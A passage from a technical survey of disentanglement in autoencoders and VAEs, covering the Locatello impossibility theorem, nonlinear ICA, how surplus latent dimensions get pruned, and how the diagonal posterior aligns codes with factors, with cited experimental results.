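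The same is true of methods that select the principal directions. *PCAE* (2026) notes that penalising the latent dimensions by different amounts makes a linear autoencoder learn those directions in order, but that this doesn't extend to nonlinear autoencoders. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) proves that a linear VAE also identifies them, because of its KL term. But principal directions are unique only if the data vary by different amounts along them, which *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) states as an assumption. In a linear version of the blob example, h and v have equal variance, so the two diagonals are principal directions too.

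The probability falls steeply in the illustration because every row is drawn independently, so each new dimension multiplies it by about 2/9. In a real network, all the latent dimensions are trained together on the same loss, and whatever aligns one of them with a factor may also align the others. If 22% of training runs aligned every dimension, the rest aligned none, and every factor was still represented, the success rate would be 22% for any D. The counting argument supports the strong form of the claim only to the extent that the directions of the latent dimensions are determined independently, which is an empirical question.

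### The impossibility theorem

A second argument for mixing holds however training behaves. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no method can be guaranteed to find the factors from the data alone, without further assumptions.

Let s consist of K independent factors, with K at least 2, and suppose that they have a probability density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible factor values to itself, with two properties:

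- f(s) has exactly the same distribution as s.
- Every component of f(s) depends on every factor. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂sⱼ is nonzero for all i and j at almost every point.

The proof constructs f in four steps.

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, the fraction of cases in which that factor is no larger. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each of these numbers by the value that has the same cumulative probability under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The result is a list n of K independent Gaussian variables.
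3. Multiply n by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix is one that rotates or reflects a space without changing any distances.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each number returns to the scale of the original factor.

The third step mixes the factors without changing the joint distribution of the Gaussians. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(n₁² + … + n_K²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, which A preserves. The rotated numbers are therefore still independent Gaussians, and the fourth step gives them the original distributions. The other steps apply an increasing function to each number separately, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂sⱼ equals Aᵢⱼ times positive quantities. Since Aᵢⱼ isn't zero, the derivative isn't zero either.

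Suitable matrices are easy to find. Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2wwᵀ, where w is a unit vector with first entry √α and all other entries equal. Every α between 0 and 1/2 gives a different matrix. For K = 2 and α = 0.2, the rows of A are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6).

For the blob images, let h and v be uniform between 0 and 1. A blob at h = 0.9 and v = 0.5 has Gaussian values of about 1.28 and 0. Multiplying by A gives 0.77 and −1.03, and converting back to the uniform scale gives 0.78 and 0.15. If the blob moves horizontally to h = 0.5, both of these new numbers change to 0.5, even though v stays the same.

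The new numbers, p and q, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, like h and v. The images could come from either of two processes. One draws h and v at random and renders the blob at that position. The other draws p and q at random, converts them to a position with the inverse of f, and renders the blob there. Both produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a learning method given only the images can't distinguish the two processes and must treat them identically. If its code separates either pair, h and v or p and q, it mixes the other.

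Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with unlimited data. Calling h and v the real factors, as most people would, relies on an assumption about what a factor is. Such assumptions can be enough to make the factors recoverable. Simon and colleagues prove this for factors that change the image in mutually perpendicular directions, given some further conditions.

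### The older result in nonlinear ICA

The theorem has a long history in independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for unmixing signals. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the problem to classical factor analysis, where any rotation of Gaussian factors explains the data equally well.

Non-Gaussian factors solve the problem for linear mixtures. If h and v are uniform, h + v and h − v are uncorrelated but not independent. For example, when h + v is close to its maximum of 2, both positions must be close to 1, so h − v must be close to 0. A method restricted to linear codes could therefore reject the diagonals by testing for independence. But a flexible nonlinear code can transform the diagonals to remove that dependence, as f does.

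Georges Darmois published a simple way of doing this in 1952. The first component can be almost any function of the data, such as h + v. The second is the cumulative probability of h − v among only the blobs with the same h + v. It is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of h + v, so the two components are independent. Since this works for almost any first component, independence alone doesn't single out the true factors.

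Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and constructed families of them. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Hyvärinen summarises their fuller 1999 paper as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique" and proposing a restriction that makes it unique. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 1999 result as a slight generalisation of Darmois's construction and the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on it. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and say their main novelty is explicitly constructing codes that are completely entangled with each other.

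### What the theorem leaves open

The number of latent dimensions D does not appear in the theorem. Adding spare dimensions that are always zero would change the two codes to (h, v, 0, 0) and (p, q, 0, 0) but leave the argument unchanged. The theorem therefore supports only the weak form of the claim.

It also doesn't show how often training mixes the factors. Locatello and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for the structure of real data, and that some models may naturally converge to the code that separates the true factors. They conclude that success requires inductive biases in both the models and the data sets. A bias in the model narrows the choice of codes, but the remaining codes match the true factors only if the data suit that bias, as with the absolute-value penalty on B and C.

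The formal statement also covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It requires them to have a density, which excludes factors with a fixed list of values, such as shape in dSprites. For such factors, a simpler argument often works. For example, the blob positions in a 32-by-32 grid can be relabelled in any order, and if all 1,024 positions are equally likely, the new row and column labels are still uniform and independent. Most relabellings completely scramble the original row and column. They also place neighbouring positions far apart in the code, so a network that tends to learn smooth functions is unlikely to find them.

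### What the surplus adds

Surplus dimensions also make room for redundancy, which neither argument captures by itself. If a smooth, noiseless code preserves K continuous factors in exactly K dimensions, two of those dimensions can't both carry only the factor a, because the other K − 2 would then have to carry the remaining K − 1 factors, which is impossible. A modular code that preserves every factor must therefore also be compact, which is why the last two columns of the first table agree when D = K. With surplus dimensions, a modular code can preserve every factor without being compact.

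*Who Guards the Guardians?* classifies the codes that become possible when D is larger than K. The examples below follow its categories.

| Type of code | Example with two factors | Modular? | Compact? | Also possible when D = K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | (1.3a, −0.7b, 0.9a, −1.5b) | Yes | No | No |
| Split factors | (sin a, cos a, sin b, cos b) | Yes | No | No |
| Separate factors with a mixed extra | (tanh a, b³, ab) | Only the first two dimensions | No | No |
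| Linear mixtures | (a + b, a − b, a + 2b, 2a − b) | No | No | Yes, with fewer dimensions |

Only the linear mixtures have a direct counterpart in a model without spare dimensions, which could encode a and b as (a + b, a − b). Duplicates and split factors still encode a and b in separate dimensions, so they count as failures only if the definition of disentanglement requires compactness, meaning that each factor is encoded in a single dimension.

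Redundancy is also easier to detect than the mixing in the impossibility theorem. In a smooth code without noise, K factors determine all D numbers, so active surplus dimensions can't be independent of the rest. Duplicate dimensions are correlated, and if two dimensions encode the sine and cosine of an angle, their squares add up to 1. These patterns can be found without knowing the factors. The mixed variables p and q are independent, so tests for dependence can't reveal the mixing.

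Removing redundant dimensions does not necessarily separate the factors. For factors a and b, dropping the repeated dimensions from (a, a, b, b) leaves (a, b), but dropping them from (a + b, a − b, a + b, a − b) leaves (a + b, a − b), which is as mixed as before. The spare dimensions in the second code only repeated a mixture that could have arisen without them. In (a, b, a + b), only the extra dimension is mixed. Both factors can be recovered after deleting any one of the three dimensions, but they are separate only if the deleted dimension is a + b.

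## What do trained autoencoders do with dimensions they do not need?

A plain autoencoder tends to use all its latent dimensions, but a VAE often switches some off because the KL term penalises each active dimension separately. The harm that extra dimensions can do to a VAE therefore depends on how reliably training switches them off.

### Why switching a dimension off pays

Suppose a VAE with a four-number code already encodes the blob's horizontal position h in z₁ and its vertical position v in z₂. The third dimension, z₃, has nothing useful to add. Training then tends to switch it off in four steps:

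1. The value of z₃ includes random noise, which makes the reconstruction slightly worse. Training therefore shrinks the weights that connect z₃ to the decoder.
2. When those weights are close to zero, z₃ hardly affects the image any more, and only the KL term still depends on it.
3. The KL piece for z₃ falls to zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, so training moves the encoder towards those values for every image.
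4. The dimension now passes only noise of variance 1. Any weight the decoder still gives it does more damage than before, so the weights shrink further.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2017) analysed this mechanism in *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* and found it counterintuitive, because a penalty on μ² normally produces many small values, not exact zeros. The zeros arise only because the KL term and the decoder weights act together.

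The VAE loss also penalizes copies of a useful dimension. If z₁ tracks h with σ = 0.1, it adds about 2.3 nats per image to the loss. With a second copy of h in z₃, the decoder could average the two, so each could have √2 times as much noise for the same precision. Each copy would then add about 1.96 nats, for a total of 3.9. The loss is therefore about 1.6 nats per image lower for the code (h, v, 0, 0) than for (h, v, h, 0).

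Dai and colleagues proved that, for linear decoders, the best solution has no redundant dimensions, however large D is. The result depends on the usual diagonal posterior. If the posterior can be any Gaussian, the model can rotate the code without increasing its loss and spread the same information over more dimensions.

### How many dimensions the best solution keeps

The images that a set of factors can generate usually form a manifold, a smooth surface that can have any number of dimensions. The blob images form a two-dimensional manifold, however many pixels each image has. Let r be the dimension of the manifold. If K continuous factors each change the image in a different way, then r = K.

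Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, considered a decoder that outputs an image x̂ plus Gaussian noise of variance γ in each of d pixels. Training adjusts γ along with the networks. Apart from a constant, twice the loss for an image x is

‖x − x̂‖²/γ + d ln γ + 2KL.

The second term decreases without limit as γ approaches zero, so training favours a small γ. To keep the first term from growing, the squared error has to shrink in proportion to γ, and so does the noise variance σ² in every active dimension. Each active dimension contributes −ln σ² to 2KL, which is about −ln γ. With A active dimensions, the total is

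(d − A) ln γ + terms that stay bounded.

Each unnecessary active dimension therefore adds roughly ½ ln(1/γ) to the loss, or 4.6 nats when γ = 0.0001. But if A is less than r, the decoder can't reproduce every image, and as γ shrinks, the remaining error divided by γ grows much faster than the logarithm falls, so the loss is lowest when A = r.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2023) formalized this argument in *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, proving that if D is at least r, every global optimum has exactly r active dimensions in the limit of small γ. They note that earlier work had proved this only for linear decoders. The theorem assumes very flexible networks and a manifold that can be smoothly flattened into ordinary r-dimensional space. A circle can't be flattened this way, so the theorem doesn't cover periodic factors such as orientation.

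### When training finds the right number

In 2017, Dai and colleagues tested whether VAEs trained in practice use the right number of latent dimensions. For each example, they passed 20 random numbers through a fixed network with two hidden layers to produce 400 values. They then trained VAEs with 30 latent dimensions on those values, using encoders and decoders of different depths. They counted a latent dimension as in use if its set of decoder weights was at least 5% as large as the largest dimension's set. The table gives averages over ten runs, with a range where the result depended on the encoder.

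| Hidden layers in the decoder | Latent dimensions in use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 20.4 to 21.1 |
| 2 | 20.0 to 21.0 |
| 3 | 20.0 |

A decoder without hidden layers can produce only flat surfaces, and a curved 20-dimensional surface generally fits only inside a flat one with more dimensions. The ten extra latent dimensions were therefore useful to that model. Once the decoder could produce a sufficiently curved surface, training removed them. Dai and colleagues found no plain autoencoder that could remove its extra dimensions in this way.

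Zheng and colleagues trained VAEs with 20 latent dimensions on artificial data with two to ten underlying dimensions. The number of active latent dimensions matched the number of underlying dimensions in 13 of 15 settings and was too low in the other two.

The number of latent dimensions a VAE keeps active can depend heavily on how training starts. Zheng and colleagues used data with ten underlying dimensions and varied only the initial value of γ, where a larger γ gives reconstruction errors less weight. The VAE ended with ten active dimensions when γ started at e⁻²⁰, eight when it started at 1, and one when it started at e²⁰. A large γ early in training can let the KL term switch off dimensions that the model needs, and later training doesn't always recover them.

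### Two positions spread over four dimensions

A standard VAE can also keep too many dimensions. In Burgess and colleagues' 2018 blob experiment, the models had ten latent dimensions, and two would have been enough. The standard VAE, with β = 1, used four. When Burgess and colleagues changed these one at a time, most small changes moved the decoded blob a small, consistent distance, but at some points it jumped. Reconstructions near the jumps were often poor, and some contained two blobs. The β-VAE, with β = 150, used two dimensions, and changing either one moved the blob smoothly.

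They attribute the difference to how much the posteriors of different images overlap. A heavier KL term encourages broad posteriors, which overlap more, so the noisy code for one image may be decoded as another image. This mistake adds little reconstruction error if the two images are nearly the same. Strong KL pressure therefore favours a code in which neighbouring values represent neighbouring blob positions. With weaker pressure, the code can be smooth in patches, with breaks between them.

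The four active dimensions don't contradict the theorem of Zheng and colleagues, because the decoder in the blob experiment output a probability for each pixel, not an image with learned Gaussian noise, and training may not have reached the global optimum. Burgess and colleagues show only one model of each kind, so it's unclear how often a standard VAE breaks up the code like this.

### How factors enter the code one at a time

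Raising the weight of the KL term removes useful dimensions as well as surplus ones. For a decoder with fixed Gaussian noise, multiplying the KL weight by β has the same effect as multiplying the noise variance γ by β. Dai and colleagues showed that a linear VAE with fixed noise encodes only the directions in which the data vary by more than that noise. Raising β therefore makes the model drop directions, starting with those in which the data vary least, and lowering β brings them back.

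Burgess and colleagues measured the order in which the factors of dSprites appear. They replaced the encoder with the true factor values and gave each factor its own noisy channel. The loss kept the total KL close to a target that rose from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, only the two positions carried any information, and they shared it equally. Scale began to carry information at about 6 nats, followed by shape and orientation. Reconstructions had the right position at 3.1 nats, the right size at 7.3, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8.

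Position comes first because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place causes large errors. Further precision about position helps less and less, until information about scale improves the image more. The experiment establishes only this order, because the factors already had separate channels.

Burgess and colleagues then applied the same gradual increase to a β-VAE with an ordinary encoder, ten latent dimensions and a coloured version of dSprites. Eight dimensions became active. Five controlled vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation, and three controlled colour. The other two had almost no KL and no effect on the image. They judged what each dimension controlled by looking at the decoder's output, without a disentanglement score.

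"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" gradually raises the target for the KL term during training, which lets the latent code carry more information. It suggests that a factor encoded late naturally takes its own dimension, because the model can then add it without disturbing the others. If so, spare dimensions could help as the target rises, because later factors could use them. But the rising target is explicit pressure, so the result doesn't show that a standard VAE would do the same.

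### The right number of dimensions can still be mixed

A model can find the right number of dimensions without aligning them with the factors. In the linear version of the blob example, a VAE can encode the two diagonals as efficiently as h and v, and either code has exactly two active dimensions.

Dai and Wipf give an example with four pictures of faces that differ in sex and age. One code uses z₁ for sex and z₂ for age. Another uses z₁ for age, and sets z₂ to 1 for a young man or an old woman and to 0 otherwise. In both codes, the two numbers are independent and together identify the picture. But in the second, changing z₁ alone turns a young woman into an old man. In their experiments, Dai and Wipf could not consistently reproduce a stable disentangled code, even though by their analysis the best solution has the right number of dimensions.

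Switching off the surplus dimensions still removes one source of failure, because K active dimensions leave no room for duplicates. The remaining problem is the same as in a model with D = K.

### Why a noiseless encoder can't leave a dimension empty

The noise in the code matters because many models try to make the codes of the whole data set match a prior that fills all D dimensions. *On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Rubenstein, Schölkopf and Tolstikhin, 2018) studies a model that does this directly. A VAE compares each image's posterior with the prior, whereas a Wasserstein autoencoder compares the pooled codes of all images with it, so its encoder can be deterministic and add no noise.

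In one experiment, a deterministic autoencoder with two latent dimensions was trained on images of a grey square whose only factor was its shade (K = 1). The prior was spread evenly over a box. A continuous, deterministic encoder can map a single factor only to a curve, which has no area and so can't fill the box. Training made the curve wind back and forth through the box, so both dimensions changed with the shade, although one would have been enough. A sample of 100 codes looked fairly evenly spread, and only a larger sample revealed the curve.

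With a noisy encoder, each image instead occupied a tall, thin box within the larger one. One dimension encoded the shade and the other contained only noise, so the pooled codes could match the prior even though the second dimension carried no information. Dai and Wipf observed the same division in VAEs trained on faces and handwritten digits. Adding noise along an active direction changed the output image considerably, but adding it along an inactive one had no effect.

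On photographs of faces, however, the Wasserstein autoencoder didn't switch off most of its surplus dimensions. Rubenstein and colleagues trained models with 32, 64, 128 and 256 latent dimensions and expected the noisy encoders to fill unneeded dimensions with noise, but the noise shrank to nearly nothing in almost all dimensions. They were unsure why, but the loss of a Wasserstein autoencoder has no term like the VAE's −ln σ², which penalises low noise for each image. Newly generated images were best at 64 dimensions and much worse at 256, whether the encoder was noisy or deterministic.

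Adding a penalty on |ln σ²|, which is zero at σ = 1, largely solved the problem. With a well-chosen penalty weight, a model with 256 dimensions generated images about as good as those of the best deterministic model. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this replaces the search for the right number of latent dimensions with a search for the right weight. On dSprites, the best of these models scored 98.8% on an early disentanglement metric despite having 16 latent dimensions, eleven more than the number of factors, although that metric does not penalise duplicate dimensions.

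### When different images need different dimensions

The theorem of Zheng and colleagues assumes that the data lie on a single manifold, but real data may lie on several. A handwritten 1, for example, can probably vary in fewer ways than an 8, so a model may need some dimensions for an 8 that it does not need for a 1.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) explains why a standard VAE is bad at using different dimensions for different images. An inactive dimension sends noise of variance 1 to the decoder. The decoder usually blocks this noise by setting that dimension's weights to zero, but these weights are the same for every image. A dimension that only some images need therefore has to keep nonzero weights for all of them, and the VAE tends to settle on one fixed set of active dimensions.

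On 500,000 points divided among three flat four-dimensional manifolds, a VAE used 13 dimensions for each manifold, close to the 12 it would need to give every manifold its own four. VAEase, a modified VAE, multiplies each latent value by 1 − σ before passing it to the decoder. This reduces an inactive dimension to about zero for that input and leaves one with a small σ almost unchanged. VAEase used five, four and four dimensions on the same three manifolds. On curved manifolds of dimension 5, 5, 10 and 10, the VAE used between 17 and 21 dimensions for each, while VAEase used 5, 5, 11 and 11.

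Zheng and colleagues found a similar limitation in 2023, even when they gave the model a label for the manifold each point came from. On five manifolds with one to five dimensions, a VAE with D = 40 used four dimensions for all of them. It matched the true number for each once they added an attention layer, which let the decoder use different active dimensions for different points.

A categorical factor, such as an object's shape, can affect disentanglement by dividing the data into separate manifolds. If a VAE encoded the position of squares in one pair of dimensions and the position of hearts in another, it would use four active dimensions for position, although any single image needs only two.

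### What changes when only D changes

The strong form of the claim is that raising D with everything else fixed makes separation less likely. Some experiments have varied D on fixed data, but they counted active dimensions and did not measure disentanglement.

Dai and colleagues trained VAEs with between 3 and 40 latent dimensions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The number of dimensions the models used levelled off at about 15. Zheng and colleagues later ran a smaller comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

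| Data and measure | D = 5 | D = 16 | D = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: active dimensions | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| MNIST: reconstruction error | 14.9 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST: active dimensions | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST: reconstruction error | 13.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |

Doubling D from 16 to 32 added one active dimension on MNIST and none on Fashion-MNIST. The reconstruction error still fell, so the larger models had not learned the same solution with more dimensions switched off.

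These counts are not reliable estimates of K, which is unknown for both data sets. Lu and colleagues reported an average of 18 active dimensions for a VAE on MNIST, using different networks and a different rule for counting a dimension as active. When Zheng and colleagues let the noise in different latent dimensions be correlated, the number of active dimensions on MNIST fell from 13 to 8 and the reconstruction improved. Training with a diagonal posterior had evidently not produced the smallest adequate code.

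The levelling off weakens the counting argument for VAEs. For random linear codes, the chance of a nearly modular code fell from 2.5% with two dimensions to 3 in 10 million with ten. But a ten-dimensional VAE that switches off eight dimensions has only two left to align, so the 2.5% figure applies. If it keeps four, as in the blob experiment of Burgess and colleagues, the chance is 0.21%. In this illustration, increasing D does harm only if more surplus dimensions stay active.

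A plain autoencoder, trained without any added penalty, uses all its latent dimensions. Dai and colleagues found this on MNIST at every latent size they tried, up to 40 dimensions.

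## Why do variational autoencoders sometimes separate factors unprompted?

VAEs achieve some alignment between latent dimensions and data factors without any term designed for it, and switching off surplus dimensions doesn't account for this alignment. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) compared models with five latent dimensions on dSprites, which has five factors. On a variant of MIG, plain autoencoders averaged 0.09, standard VAEs 0.21 and β-VAEs 0.33. All three scores are low, but Rolínek and colleagues attribute the VAEs' advantage over plain autoencoders to the diagonal posterior, which keeps the noise in each latent dimension independent. The title calls this an accident because the diagonal posterior was chosen for simplicity.

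### What the noise costs

Suppose a VAE already reconstructs its images well from the means μ. Think of an image as a point with one coordinate per pixel, and let ℓⱼ be the distance that the decoded image moves when zⱼ increases by one unit. Noise of variance σⱼ² in that dimension adds about ℓⱼ²σⱼ² to the squared error. If the decoder has Gaussian noise of variance γ, the part of the loss that depends on σⱼ is

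½(ℓⱼ²σⱼ²/γ + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ²).

This is smallest at σⱼ² = 1/(1 + ℓⱼ²/γ), so a dimension with a large effect on the image gets little noise. Substituting this value and adding up the dimensions gives, apart from a constant,

½ Σⱼ ln(1 + ℓⱼ²/γ).

Rotating the code and undoing the rotation in the decoder does not change the reconstructions from the means or the total of the μ² terms, but it does change the lengths ℓⱼ. The sum of their squares stays the same, but the loss increases with the product of the terms 1 + ℓⱼ²/γ, which is smaller when the terms are more unequal. The rotation with the lowest loss therefore gives one dimension the largest possible effect, the next dimension the largest of what remains, and so on. Principal component analysis chooses its directions in the same way. At this rotation, the effects of different latent dimensions are perpendicular.

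Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latent numbers, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared coefficients sum to 50 for x and 3 for y. For a fixed total precision, the expected error from the noise is at least 24.5 units. After a 45° rotation of the code, the sums are 30.5 and 22.5, and the minimum error rises to 52.4 units.

Even the original code can be improved slightly, because the effects of x and y are not exactly perpendicular. Rotating the code about 5° further makes the effects perpendicular and lowers the error to 23.2. If x and y were the real factors, training would therefore move the code slightly away from them.

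The same formula gives the extra loss of 1.6 nats for a second copy of the blob's horizontal position, so pruning and alignment come from the same part of the loss.

### Unequal and equal variances

Now take two independent factors, a and b, each with variance 1. Suppose they change the image in perpendicular directions, with squared lengths A and B. These are also the variances that the two factors cause in the images. Rotating the code by an angle θ changes the squared lengths to A cos²θ + B sin²θ and A sin²θ + B cos²θ, whose product is

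AB + (A − B)² sin²θ cos²θ.

If A and B differ, the product is smallest only at multiples of 90°, where the rotation just reorders the dimensions or changes their signs, so the alignment is otherwise unique. If A = B, the second term is zero for every θ, so any mixture of a and b gives the same product as the separated code.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training linear β-VAEs with two latent dimensions on points spread evenly over a square and mapped linearly into three dimensions. When the two sides had the same scale, each of four restarts produced a code at an arbitrary angle. Stretching one side made the alignment much more reliable. The last column below applies the formula above, assuming γ is small.

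| Ratio of the two scales | Disentanglement score | Extra loss for a 45° mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 0.017 nats |
| 1.5 | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 0.080 nats |

In this simple setting, a difference of less than a tenth of a nat was enough for nearly perfect alignment. The linear VAE responds only to variance, which is the same in every direction for a square, so it can't reject the square's diagonals the way a test for independence can.

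### Does the objective depend on rotation?

Mathieu and colleagues proved that the β-VAE objective stays the same when the code and its noise are rotated together. A rotation R changes the mean μ to Rμ and the covariance matrix S to RSRᵀ. Because the theorem rotates the noise too, it does not necessarily conflict with the mechanism described above.

Suppose S is diagonal, with variances 0.01 and 0.04. After a 45° rotation, both variances are 0.025 and the covariance between the two dimensions is 0.015 in absolute value. A posterior with a full covariance matrix can represent this noise, but a diagonal one can't, and the best diagonal approximation raises the loss by 0.22 nats. The matrix stays diagonal under every rotation only if the original variances are equal, which is the case A = B again. The two results are therefore consistent. Mathieu and colleagues note that restricting the posterior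 to be diagonal can let β influence disentanglement indirectly.

If the diagonal posterior is responsible, removing it should lower the scores. Rolínek and colleagues gave the β-VAE a full covariance matrix, and its average score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the plain autoencoder's. In 2026, Simon and colleagues replaced the diagonal posterior with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can give the noise a more flexible shape. They kept the rest of the architecture and the training the same and averaged over ten runs.

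| Data and score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 3D Shapes, MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3D Shapes, DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Both versions have the same prior, which encourages independent latent dimensions. If this prior were the main cause of separation, a more flexible posterior should have helped, since it can match the prior better. Simon and colleagues add that normalizing flows trained on their own also encourage independent codes but don't usually disentangle.

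The effect of β is less settled. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, trained VAEs on dSprites with ten latent dimensions, five more than the data has factors. Disentanglement broadly rose with β when the posterior covariance was diagonal but showed no clear trend when it was full. Mathieu and colleagues found that raising β did not improve disentanglement on the same data with the usual prior, though they used a different metric and saw very large variation between training runs. Priors with unequal variances, which also break the rotational symmetry, improved their scores.

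### From linear to curved codes

With a nonlinear decoder, a latent dimension can affect different images differently, so the argument applies separately around each image, over a region about as wide as the noise. Rolínek and colleagues proved that if the reconstructions from the means stay fixed and the noise is small, the effects of the active dimensions are perpendicular at every minimum of the remaining optimization problem. One of their assumptions is that each dimension is either precise or almost pure noise. They checked it in models with ten latent dimensions, where a simplified KL term based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the true one for at least the last 90% of training.

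Perpendicular effects alone don't separate the factors. A ball's position on a field can be written as horizontal and vertical coordinates or as a distance and an angle from the centre. In both descriptions, changing each coordinate separately moves the ball in perpendicular directions at every point.

Allen works out what else is needed. Let J be the matrix whose columns are the effects of the latent dimensions on the image, and let H contain the decoder's second derivatives. For a Gaussian posterior with covariance S, the objective is at its best when

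S⁻¹ = I + (1/βγ) E[JᵀJ − (x − x̂)ᵀH],

where x̂ is the decoded image and the average is over the noise in the code. A diagonal posterior can satisfy this only if the right-hand side is diagonal too. JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the effects are perpendicular. Allen then proves that a decoder turns independent latent dimensions into independent components of the image distribution if and only if two conditions hold almost everywhere:

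- The effects of different latent dimensions are perpendicular.
- The size of each dimension's effect depends only on that dimension's own value.

The distance-and-angle code fails the second condition, because a given change of angle moves the ball further when it is far from the centre.

If the true generating process and the learned decoder both meet these conditions and produce the same distribution of images, the VAE recovers the independent components up to order and sign. Recovery also requires a condition on the curvature of the log-density that excludes ties between components. In the linear Gaussian case, this condition reduces to unequal variances.

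However, the VAE recovers components of the image distribution, which may differ from the factors somebody had in mind. In the three-output example, suppose that x and y are independent and Gaussian. A linear VAE recovers the two perpendicular directions, about 5° away. Allen doesn't regard this as a failure, because the images contain no information about which of the two descriptions generated them, but it is still the wrong answer for someone who wanted x and y.

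Independent factors are easier to recover when they aren't Gaussian. The recovery proof by Simon and colleagues allows at most one Gaussian factor but doesn't require unequal variances. The blob images show why non-Gaussian factors help. A round blob changes the image equally whether it moves horizontally or vertically, so in a linear model, rotating the latent dimensions wouldn't change the loss. But the blob's positions fill a square evenly, while the prior is a bell curve, so a nonlinear decoder has to move the blob less per unit of z₁ near the left and right edges. At mid-height, 1.5 standard deviations to the right of the centre, a step in z₁ moves the blob about a third as far as the same step in z₂. Because of this difference, mixing the dimensions raises the loss, by about 0.3 nats per image for a 45° mixture, averaged over all positions with little noise.

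This preference does not guarantee separation, since the standard VAE spread two positions over four dimensions. Allen suggests several reasons. The identity constrains only an average over the noise, so unwanted terms can cancel without each being zero. It also applies only to parts of the code that the posteriors cover, and the second condition follows only approximately. A larger β widens the posteriors and so extends the region where the constraint applies. *Disentangling Disentanglement*, a shorter account of the work, still lists why separation is unreliable as an open question.

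### Changing the images but not the factors

If the alignment depends on variance in the images, small changes to the images should disrupt it even when the factors stay the same. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested this on dSprites and 3D Shapes. They altered each set in three steps:

1. They trained β-VAEs from many random starts and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled by MIG.
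2. They froze both encoders and trained a further network to add a faint pattern to each image, computed from its true factor values. The pattern had to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. They applied the patterns to the whole set and trained new models from scratch, with ten random starts for each setting.

The pattern could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3D Shapes, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives average MIG scores. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE are VAEs with an added penalty on dependence between latent dimensions. SlowVAE is based on the assumption that factors change sparsely over time. PCL, which is not a VAE, also learns from the order of images in time.

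| Model | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, every VAE lost more than half its score on the altered images but nothing from random noise, while PCL's score barely changed. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone also lowered several scores and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hides factors that cause little variance, such as orientation. Retuning the models on the altered 3D Shapes images restored some disentanglement, but only at penalties strong enough to start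 switching off dimensions the models needed.

The entangled models also tended to mix factors in a consistent way. In the 3D Shapes examples that Zietlow and colleagues inspected, two latent dimensions together encoded wall hue as the angle around their centre and orientation as the distance from it. This suggests that the entangled codes are competing solutions rather than random rotations, and that a small change in the images can determine which solution a model learns.

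In *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2023), Michlo, Klein and James measured the distance between two images by the reconstruction loss, usually the mean squared difference between pixels. In the standard test sets, this distance tends to grow as a factor moves further from its starting value. As in the blob experiment, noise in the code encourages the model to give similar images neighbouring codes, so the code follows the factors when images with similar pixels also have similar factor values.

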